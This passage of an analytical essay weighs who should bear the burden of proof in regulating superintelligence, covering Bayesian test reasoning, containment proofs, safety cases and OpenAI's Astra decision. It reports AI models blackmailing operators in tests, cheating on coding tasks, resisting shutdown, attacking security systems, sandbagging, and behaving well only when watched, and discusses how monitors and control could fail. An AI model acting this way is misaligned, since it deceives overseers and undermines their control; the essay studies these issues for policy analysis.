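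This history is a strong argument against stopping all work on AI and asking theorists to solve the problem. It is a weaker argument against a delay that lets researchers study existing models, which are far more capable than anything the early theorists had. If there really is a lot to learn from those models, researchers could keep learning from them for some time without building larger ones. Progress would presumably slow at some point, but nobody knows when.

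### The plan for 2040

The AI Futures Project has proposed a delay that involves a good deal of building. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July, describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the delay would work. The two countries would bring nearly all advanced AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. They would jointly set and raise a ceiling on capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI that matches the most brilliant people and put large numbers of these systems to work on alignment. The systems would stay in guarded buildings with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades,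 and AI from other companies and countries would monitor them. A defender of the plan could therefore answer Decker that the researchers would not be doing pure theory, since they would have highly capable systems built with the same techniques that may lead to superintelligence.

So Plan A accepts that people learn by building AI, and proposes stopping just short of superintelligence. It is unclear whether the lessons would carry over to it. The delay would also be dangerous. The waiting example assumes that nothing can go wrong during the delay, but under Plan A people would be running millions of AI systems as clever as the cleverest humans. With *D* at 100, each percentage point of risk during the delay adds 1 to the expected loss, as much as the whole delay did in the example.

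The authors also see benefits in a delay beyond research. Kokotajlo told Axios, for its *First look* at the plan, that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. The authors count job losses and the concentration of power among those problems.

### How long to wait

Alexander gives several reasons why a delay of fifty years would not be better than a delay of ten. Treaties tend to collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last of the strategic arms treaties between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, but a government that had hidden the other 1.5% might build a decisive AI system with them after more than a decade. Cheaper training would eventually make the agreement impossible to verify, as Miotti also fears. During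 the delay, the world would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a well-aligned AI might help prevent.

In the example, the loss from waiting another year grows over time, while the amount left to learn presumably shrinks. There is therefore a best length for a delay, but estimates of it differ widely. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up their work. Some readers who discussed the plan when the AI Futures Project announced it wanted more than 25 years, and one suggested using the time to raise human intelligence. One of the plan's authors replied that a large improvement across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years.

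A delay of 25 years would probably need a different justification from a delay of two. Amodei's case depends on specific research that people could do now on particular models. The longer proposals depend more on the hope that later generations will be wiser or better equipped. That hope is reasonable, but a government would find it difficult to define in advance what it must learn before ending the delay.

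### Rivals who do not comply

A restriction that binds only some developers removes only some of the risk, which lowers *e*. Suppose one country's ban would work perfectly at home, but four fifths of the risk comes from elsewhere. Then *e* is 0.2, and the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. The ban might even increase the total risk if it let a more reckless rival build advanced AI first. If the total risk rose, *e* would be negative, and no estimate of *p* would justify the ban on these grounds.

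In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei explained that he considers a pause infeasible partly because of this argument. Fudan University's centre for AI governance, summarising a 2026 Anthropic report, gives a more careful version, that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less than well-resourced laboratories in several countries pausing together under the same conditions, with effective verification.

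In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri questions what a country gains by racing instead, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up so quickly, a lead gained by dropping safety rules will not last. The same figures weaken the case for restricting AI in one country alone, because others would soon build what it had declined to build. Short leads therefore make an agreement more valuable to both sides.

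An agreement might raise *e* a great deal, but the share of chips that inspectors can find is a poor measure of how much. The hidden 1.5% might pose almost no risk for ten years and a serious risk after that. In the discussion of Plan A, one reader objected that controls on data centres would fail if researchers discovered a learning method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan includes significant efforts to slow such discoveries. Someone who thinks the discovery is likely should assign a low *e* to any restriction that covers only hardware, and should perhaps also favour limits on what researchers may publish, which would add to *K*.

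Claims about rivals need evidence just as claims about control do. A company that says a treaty would fail is making a forecast about *e*, which may be as hard to support as any forecast about superintelligence. A law that assigns one side the burden of proof on *p* does not settle who should lose if the evidence about *e* or *K* is inconclusive.

### What the formula leaves out

A single figure for *D* doesn't show how much the damage from failures of control can vary. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, while the worst failure would cause human extinction. An average over such outcomes depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction, which is the hardest to estimate. A government may therefore learn little about *pD* from evidence that small failures are common, unless small failures make large ones more likely.

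The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Two policies can have the same expected value even if one lets a few people risk everyone else's lives. Someone who thinks such a risk requires consent will want a higher standard for developers than the formula implies.

More capable AI would presumably bring greater benefits as well as greater damage. If *K* and *D* grow in proportion, the threshold stays the same. But extra wealth becomes less valuable as people get richer, as in Jones's model, so the benefits may not keep pace, and the threshold would then fall. A cure for ageing would add years of life, though, which might raise the threshold again.

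Some people hold what Kaivanto calls "protected values", which they refuse to trade off at all. His example is someone for whom no economic gain could justify the loss of a single species. A person who feels this way about human extinction treats *D* as infinite and so finds any risk too high, while a person who feels this way about the freedom to innovate would never accept a restriction. Kaivanto excludes protected values from his model because they rule out weighing one loss against another. They are common enough in arguments about AI that a better estimate of *p* would not change some people's minds.

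## What can be inferred about systems not yet built

The threshold formula requires an estimate of *p*, the chance that control fails, but no superintelligence exists to observe. Some people conclude that restrictions are premature because there is no evidence that superintelligence would escape control. Others conclude that building it would be reckless because there is no evidence that anyone could control it. Both can be right about the evidence, since people have been able to test so little. But neither conclusion follows without a rule about which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, or a reason to think that the missing evidence would have turned up by now if it existed.

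### When a clean test counts

Suppose a new AI system has a 20% chance of being uncontrollable, and its developer runs a test that exposes half of uncontrollable systems. For simplicity, suppose also that controllable systems always pass. Out of 100 such systems, 20 are uncontrollable and the test exposes 10 of them. Of the 90 that pass, 10 are uncontrollable. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a system is uncontrollable from 20% to about 11%.

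This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. If *q* is the starting probability that the system is uncontrollable, and *s* is the chance that the test would expose the problem, then

$$P(\text{uncontrollable} \mid \text{clean test}) = \frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)}$$

| Chance that the test would expose the problem | Probability of an uncontrollable system after a clean result |
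|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | about 18% |
| 50% | about 11% |
| 90% | about 2% |

Failing to find a problem is evidence that there isn't one only if the search had a decent chance of finding it. If the estimated chance of a problem is 20% before a test that could not have exposed it, the estimate stays at 20% however many times the developer repeats the test.

Whether a ban is worthwhile can depend on the quality of the test. In the earlier example, a fully effective ban was worthwhile if the chance of failure was above 10%. A clean result from a test that exposes half of uncontrollable systems leaves that chance at 11%, so the ban would still be worthwhile. The test would have to expose about 56% of them for a clean result to lower the chance to 10%.

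*s* is hard to measure. Researchers can plant faults in models they already control and count how many the test finds, but a capable system's own faults might be better hidden than the planted ones. The system may also behave well only because it detects signs of a test. Ten clean results from independent tests that each catch a fault a tenth of the time would lower the estimate from 20% to 8%. If all ten tests miss the same faults, they provide little more evidence than one test, and the estimate stays near 18%.

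Alarming test results need as much scrutiny as reassuring ones. If 20 out of 100 systems are uncontrollable, and half of those fail a test along with a tenth of the controllable ones, then 10 uncontrollable systems and 8 controllable ones fail. A failure therefore raises the probability that a system is uncontrollable from 20% to 56%, which is a good reason to worry but far from proof.

The starting estimate matters too. After one clean result from that test (again assuming no false alarms), an estimate of 1% falls to 0.5%, and an estimate of 90% falls to 82%. Neither drop is much reason to change policy. People who cite "no evidence" for a system that nobody has tested are mostly reporting their starting estimates.

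Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the risk from superintelligence with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could check his calculations against the same records. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects estimates of the risk from superintelligence because no such records exist, but that objection applies to low estimates as well as high ones.

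### The rule of three

Developers can measure failure rates for systems that already exist. If a system fails in a fraction *f* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask how high *f* could be before such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

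Under the rule of three, a developer who has run 300 trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The developer would need three million trials without a failure to lower that bound to one in a million. Even a low rate may not be reassuring, because a system that carried out a million tasks a day with a 1% failure rate would fail 10,000 times a day.

The rule of three applies only to the same system in the same conditions. If a model completes 3,000 trials in a sealed test environment without a failure, the rule puts its failure rate there at no more than about 0.1%. That bound does not apply to the model once it has internet access, or to its successor. A developer who argues that failure rates have fallen with each generation and will keep falling needs a reason to expect the trend to continue, which the rule does not provide.

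The rule also treats failures as random, like those of a light bulb. If a system misbehaved only when it could get away with it, its measured failure rate might be zero until it first had the chance.

These limits matter for an argument by the founders of the AI company Mechanize. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that millions of people use AI every day, in many situations that were not in the training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Without specific evidence, they consider the suspicion that AI is hiding its motives implausible, like the suspicion that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everybody.

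Daily use is good evidence about how today's AI behaves in ordinary conditions. People trust cookies from a colleague because colleagues often share food and could poison it, but almost never do. By contrast, no AI system used so far could have killed everyone, so the fact that none has done so is weak evidence about a system that could.

### Can anyone refute the warnings?

The main complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is that no evidence could count against the people who predict catastrophe. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the same complaint in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which the firm published in June 2023. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He wrote that the usual answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!", which would be a bad answer because it works for any imaginable disaster.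 He also asked how people would know that they were getting into a danger zone, which anyone who proposes triggers has to answer.

Barnett and colleagues criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares present MIRI's argument for expecting extinction and emphasise how alien an AI's preferences would be. The critics ask for predictions about earlier systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour as role-play but count bad behaviour as evidence for their argument.

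The book's online appendix lists some evidence. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, another Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is rare and recognisably human, so it does not support a theory of alien motives. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but it matters less for controllability, because an AI system that blackmails its operators is a problem whether its motives are alien or human.

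Yudkowsky and Soares's central prediction is falsifiable in principle. It would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence by current methods and everyone survived. But if the prediction is right, nobody will be able to use the result of that test. A claim that is too dangerous to test may still be true, but the lack of a test is a reason to distrust anyone who is very confident that it is true or that it is false.

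Another reply is that people have already tested some predictions about weaker systems. AI safety researchers had long warned that AI systems would learn to deceive people and avoid shutdown to protect their goals. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that such fears "would only be relevant in a fantasy world". Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reports that researchers have since found large models doing these things. The safety researchers' prediction has held up better than LeCun's, although the cause of the behavior is less clear. In one shutdown experiment, the resistance disappeared when researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing its task, which looks more like confusion about instructions than a drive to survive.

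The early predictions have a mixed record. *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026) used Claude to assess documents written before 2015, and the model described Yudkowsky as both the most wrong and the most prescient of the group. An AI model's reading of loosely worded old documents is weak evidence, but the verdict seems about right. The post notes that the break-in at Hugging Face resembles what the community had predicted since the 2000s. But Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly.

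A successful prediction is also evidence only against people who predicted something else. Barnett and colleagues roughly expect capable agents that sometimes misbehave and that people then correct. The OpenAI incident is only weak evidence against that view, though it is stronger evidence against the view that AI will remain a passive tool. Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about systems more powerful than today's, so evidence from present systems cannot easily refute either side.

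### Can anyone refute the claim that control will scale?

Barnett and colleagues think that trial and error, which Wildavsky recommended for technology in general, is already making AI safer. They say models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept noticing problems and fixing them, without finding a general solution to alignment. They also reject the idea that developers will get only one try, because they expect a long middle range between AI systems that are powerless and ones that could conquer the world. Microsoft is their example of something in that range, since nobody could easily shut it down but it cannot take over the world. While AI systems are in that range, they expect people to be able to see what goes wrong and correct it.

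This forecast is plausible. But Andreessen asked the pessimists what would falsify their hypothesis, and the same question applies here. If good behaviour is taken as evidence that control is improving, and bad behaviour as another problem for developers to fix, then only a catastrophe would count against the forecast. The Microsoft example also assumes that problems will be visible in the middle range and that this range will last long enough for people to fix them. Microsoft is easier to correct than an AI system because it consists of people who can testify against one another and go to prison.

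Optimists could make their claim testable by committing to figures in advance. For example, they could predict that a weaker AI system will keep catching at least 90% of the sabotage attempted by a stronger one as the gap between them grows. If the share fell steadily over several generations, they would have to admit that this method of control was not scaling, while pessimists would have to lower their estimates of the chance of failure if it held up. Suppose both sides agreed that a result was twice as likely if control scales as if it doesn't. That result would lower an estimated 20% chance of failure to 11%, as the clean test did. A government could also use the agreed figures as triggers.

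Such experiments still cannot test systems more capable than those that already exist. The empiricist answer in *AI Doom and David Hume* is to build stronger AI, perhaps under stricter regulation. But someone who trusts only experience also cannot know beforehand that the next experiment is safe.

### What a computability proof can settle

Some researchers have tried to answer the question without experiments, by proving that nobody could control a superintelligence. The best-known attempt is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It presents a theorem, whereas Yampolskiy complains that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable. The theorem builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem in the 1930s, which proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever.

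Suppose a perfect harm checker could determine whether any program would ever harm people. For any program *T* and any input, someone could write a new program that first runs *T* on that input in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, harms people. The new program is harmful if, and only if, *T* eventually stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops on any input. Turing proved that no general procedure can do this, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

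To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They define containment as stopping the machine whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise, which would require the checker that the result shows to be impossible.

The proof shows that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program, but not that any particular program is uncontrollable. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge makes this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Likewise, no general method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER adds that developers could design a highly capable AI system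 not to run arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the error rate very small, though not zero, and they note that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they admit that computability theory cannot answer that question.

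An example from Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) shows the difference between what can be decided for all programs and for particular ones. A busy beaver, under one common definition, is the program that runs longest before stopping among all the simple machines of a given size that do stop. No general method can find busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that one of the hardest never stops. The bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) then settled the whole five-state case with a computer-checked proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. The longest-running machine that stops, which two researchers had found in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps.

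So people can solve particular cases of a problem that is unsolvable in general. But confirming that record took more than thirty years, and the machines involved were far simpler than any AI model. CSER also warns that real AI systems may be complex enough to have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice.

People can sometimes control a system without being able to predict what it will do. A timer that cuts the power after an hour stops any program, even if it was impossible to work out whether the program would have stopped by itself. The timer wouldn't prevent harm that takes only a minute.

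### Building from proven parts

Another way around the theorem is to build systems that are easy to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They suggest that developers start with a small set of components and operations they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment.

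An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input, so it always stops. The question is therefore decidable in principle, because a developer could check all 2ᴸ possible inputs of *L* bits. But checking them all is infeasible even for inputs of only 300 bits, about 37 characters of text, because there are roughly 10⁹⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

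Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter that checks each output as the system produces it and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output passes the filter. However, the filter needs a program that can recognise unacceptable outputs, and they say the main practical difficulty is defining what counts as unacceptable. For a superintelligence, that program might have to recognise a harmful plan that no person could understand.

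Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. But he proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system that can rewrite itself, whether its safety will survive its next change to itself. He argues that using a second AI system as a supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would be just as general and would need its own supervisor. He concludes that a safety certificate can last only for a system that has stopped rewriting itself.

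This result, too, is about all systems, so it does not rule out a cautious procedure that allows a change only if it comes with a proof of safety. Such a procedure would reject many safe changes, which Gumbau Mezquita regards as giving up some generality. A government might consider that loss acceptable.

In general, these theorems rule out a checker that always correctly returns "safe" or "unsafe", but they allow one that sometimes returns "don't know". The burden of proof determines how the law treats the systems in that last group. If developers bear it, some controllable systems will stay illegal forever because nobody can prove that they are controllable. If advocates of restriction bear it, some uncontrollable systems will be legal because nobody can prove that they are uncontrollable.

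### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) thinks people who warn of catastrophe should provide much better evidence. In *Epistemics*, he applies Carl Sagan's saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence to several beliefs common among effective altruists, including the belief that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction. He argues that such claims need more support than a demonstration that they are possible or a few suggestive considerations. An extraordinary claim is unlikely to begin with, so ordinary evidence leaves it unlikely.

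Bayes' rule supports the logic. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and someone finds evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Even this strong evidence raises the probability only to about 1%. If the claim had started at 20%, the same evidence would have raised it to about 96%. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on whether the starting probability of loss of control should be very low.

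*Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises people who defend claims about the future by assigning them a probability of, say, 1% and pointing to the enormous stakes. It argues that anyone can invent a high-stakes scenario, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, which it gives a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Since most detailed stories about the distant future exclude one another, the post reasons, most of them must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who gives one a higher probability has to argue for it.

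The philosopher Richard Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replied that this was "stacking the deck". He argued that reasonable people disagree about what is implausible in advance, so Thorstad cannot treat his own starting estimates as the default and require everyone else to provide extensive argument. Chappell thinks whoever wants to change another person's mind should offer the argument. That rule is sensible for a discussion between philosophers, but it does not help a government that has to act while they still disagree.

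Thorstad's target is also broader than the case for restricting superintelligence. He argues against longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. Its defenders often need to claim that the risk of extinction is high now, will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. A government that wants to protect people alive today needs only the first claim. Thorstad doubts that claim too, but his argument that all three are unlikely to be true together does not apply to it.

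What makes a claim extraordinary is also unclear. Deming (2016) notes that Sagan never defined the word, and that people have used the saying against well-supported mainstream science. Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, from a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, suggests that a claim is extraordinary if it includes a lot of unsupported detail or conflicts with a deep regularity in how the world works. Extreme consequences and costly remedies do not make a claim extraordinary. For example, scientists who knew that carbon dioxide traps heat could reasonably have predicted global warming before seeing any temperature records, even though the warming would break a long run of mild summers. The behaviour of the gas is the deeper regularity because it helps determine how warm summers are.

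People disagree about which past pattern is the better guide to superintelligence. Humans have so far kept overall control of their machines, which makes loss of control look extraordinary. But humans also dominate other animals largely because they are more intelligent, and by that pattern lasting control over something far more intelligent than humans would be the extraordinary outcome. Both comparisons are loose, because earlier machines did not make plans and chimpanzees did not design people. In climate forecasting, physics explains why carbon dioxide levels are a better guide to future summers than past summers are. AI researchers have no comparable theory to settle their dispute.

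The number of conditions a prediction depends on gives a little more guidance about how likely it is. Tokson describes a path to extinction with three steps. If each step had a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole path would have a 12.5% chance. The prediction that people will stay in control also depends on many conditions, since it must hold for every developer and every new system. If control had a 99% chance of holding for each of 20 systems, independently, it would have only about an 82% chance of holding for all of them.

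Most policies do not depend on a claim as strong as either of these. A much more modest claim is that the chance of losing control is above 10%, or that it is below 10%, and neither is extraordinary. Sagan's rule is a better objection to people who are almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, and to people who think the risk is practically zero.

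## Whether control can be demonstrated at all

If no developer could ever meet the burden of proof, imposing it would amount to a ban. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, raised this objection in April 2023 after Akash (2023) proposed in *Reframing the burden of proof* that companies show each model to be safe instead of leaving testers to find danger. One reason for the proposal was that independent testers would probably have less money, expertise and access than the companies. But Akash admitted that nobody could yet say concretely what evidence would establish safety beyond a reasonable doubt. One possibility the post mentioned was understanding fully, or nearly fully, how a model makes its decisions.

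One commenter replied that anyone who wants to ban AI development should say so. The commenter argued that if the government enforced the rule literally, all AI development would stop. If it enforced the rule loosely, developers might have to prove something that had little to do with safety. They might have to submit a six-thousand-page document that only companies with compliance departments could produce, or show that a model would never output a racial slur. The commenter thought the rule would make sense only if people already knew that some types of model were safe and wanted to make developers use them.

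Akash answered that requiring evidence beyond a reasonable doubt is quite different from a ban. Another reader of *Reframing the burden of proof* suggested calling it a "burden of evidence", because "proof" sounded conclusive. This reader expected that in practice a developer would report that it had put a certain amount of effort into red teaming (trying to make the model misbehave) and had found no problems.

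Requiring strong evidence is more reasonable than requiring mathematical proof, which juries don't require. But strong evidence may be unavailable too. If red teaming finds nothing, how much that result counts depends on how likely the search was to expose a problem. Some supporters of the rule did want something close to certainty, which would make the rule a ban in practice. In a comment on another copy of the post, *Shifting the burden of proof*, Greg Colbourn wrote that superintelligence would need perfect alignment with no failure modes, and that the company should have to prove it. If small risks remained, he wanted a global democratic decision, such as a unanimous vote at the UN.

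### What a safety case contains

In several industries, developers present a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds.

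Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety case whose objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million per year. The case covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use. It allows for a year of expected improvements in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and for additional training that uses up to about 10% of the original computing power. Beyond those limits, the developer must prepare a new safety case. They offer the example as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

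A safety case has to explain why test results mean that a system is safe enough, because a developer can follow every recommended procedure and still build a dangerous system. The burden of proof is on the developer from the start, since reviewers assume that the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them. Critics in other industries say that safety cases create a false sense of assurance because they are very hard to write and review well. Most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

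Testing also requires a standard set beforehand. An engineer who tests a load-bearing bar knows what range it must stay within at a given temperature and load, so the bar can pass or fail. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that audits of AI models look for many known faults but have no such standard, so they cannot show that a model is safe.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set the standard as a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of harm. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination, and 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control. Developers could support their case with evidence about how the model behaves, what happens inside it and how they trained it. They could also describe their organisation, including its information security and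 its ability to respond to an emergency.

These limits depend on a judgement about how much worse loss of control would be than the restriction. The threshold formula implies that a fully effective restriction is worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 100,000 only if loss of control would do at least 100,000 times as much harm as the restriction. That is easy to accept if loss of control means human extinction, but not if it includes incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each model, each company or each year. If 20 companies each ran a risk of 1 in 100,000 every year for 50 years, the total risk would be about 1%.

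### Too weak, or able but unwilling

Suppose a regulator asks a developer to show that a new agent will not break into other companies' computers. The developer could argue that the agent is too weak to do it, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. The evidence would be that the agent fails even when testers give it hints, extra tools and poorly defended practice targets. Real targets would be harder, so the result has a margin of safety. The agent's motives do not matter, because an agent that cannot break in will fail even if it tries or a criminal tells it to.

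This argument can fail if the testers didn't get the best performance out of the agent, if the agent underperformed on purpose, or if somebody later gives it better tools. For reasons like these, OpenAI treats any one-off measurement of a model's abilities as a lower limit. But developers can allow for some of these problems by leaving a margin, as Buhl and colleagues did for later improvements.

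Now suppose the agent can break in, and the developer argues that it reliably will not. Suppose also that the agent will have 1,000 opportunities a day, and the regulator will accept a 1% chance of a break-in over a year. The agent will have 365,000 opportunities in that year, so it may take no more than about one in 36 million. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 110 million trials without a break-in to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year would require a thousand times as many trials.

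Even that many trials would cover only situations like the ones in the tests. The developer also cannot add a margin of safety so easily. Testers can make a practice target easier than a real one, but they cannot safely tempt the agent more strongly than anything it will meet later, because the strongest temptation might be a real chance to escape human control.

The second argument therefore needs more than many tests. The developer would have to explain *why* the agent behaves well, using evidence about its training or what happens inside it. In 2024, *Affirmative safety* reported that research into how AI models work internally had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

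A LessWrong commenter suggested that checking a model for deception may be harder than preventing it. The checker has to catch a highly capable model that is trying to avoid detection, while the developer may be able to train the model so that it never becomes deceptive. If a regulator accepted only behavioural tests, companies might focus on passing them instead of preventing deception. Akash agreed that regulators should be flexible about evidence, and expected that a convincing case would probably have to explain why the training avoids deception.

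Even if a developer successfully argues that an agent reliably will not misbehave, this shows alignment, which Li and colleagues distinguish from controllability. To show controllability, the developer has to argue that people could stop the agent even if it tried to break in. That is another inability argument, since it relies on the agent being too weak to overcome its safeguards, and it becomes harder to support as agents become more capable.

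### Astra

Until recently, OpenAI relied on its models' weakness as evidence that they were safe. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling severe risks, says that the models' "own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. The company expected to need reliable safeguards soon.

That argument stopped working for hacking on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the framework, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

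If a model is critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. The company took the narrower step of pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, while other work continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

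OpenAI could defend this response by saying that it had not yet found Astra to be critical. But the instruction to halt does not specify what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. If a halt requires a finding that a model *is* critical, the burden of proof is on whoever wants the halt, but if it applies whenever the company cannot rule this out, the burden is on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI's partial pause fell between these two readings.

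OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra met the critical threshold. It also said that the company's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August.

OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was too weak, so it relied on the model's behaviour and on safeguards. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

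That is a large improvement, but it is not enough to show that Astra will reliably not attack. Even 300 such tests would allow a failure rate of about 1% under the same conditions. OpenAI also monitors Astra and can stop it automatically, but the company says such safeguards cannot replace good alignment as capabilities increase. By its own account, then, OpenAI will increasingly have to rely on the argument that its models are well aligned, which is harder to support than the argument that its safeguards work.

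The episode is also relevant to the objection that the burden of proof amounts to a ban. OpenAI decided it had met its own burden 25 days after saying it could not rule out critical capabilities. So a company can meet such a burden if the standard is low enough or the evidence is good enough, but outsiders cannot easily tell which was true of Astra.

### The burden of proof in company frameworks

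By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks built around if-then commitments, which call for additional safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold. A company has to show that its safeguards work only for models above the threshold. Buhl and colleagues argue that companies should also have to show that models below the thresholds are safe enough.

A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can still choose caution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the model's automated test scores stay below preset levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group must be confident that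 the safeguards are sufficient before it recommends release.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places the burden of proof on the company but does not set a standard of proof. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't mention a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI also judges whether it has met the burden. Its leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

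OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to confirm the release, find that lowering its safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit the exception, but the standard still depends partly on what the least careful competitor does.

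A capability must also be measurable before OpenAI will set a threshold for it. In 2025 the company did not think it understood the danger well enough to set thresholds for a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, or to undermine its own safeguards, so it listed these abilities for further research. It did set a threshold for AI that improves itself, partly because of the risk to human control. It also required additional safeguards if research found that an already dangerous model could undermine the existing ones. But an ability that nobody can measure does not by itself stop development, so a lack of evidence favours the developer for some of the abilities most relevant to loss of control.

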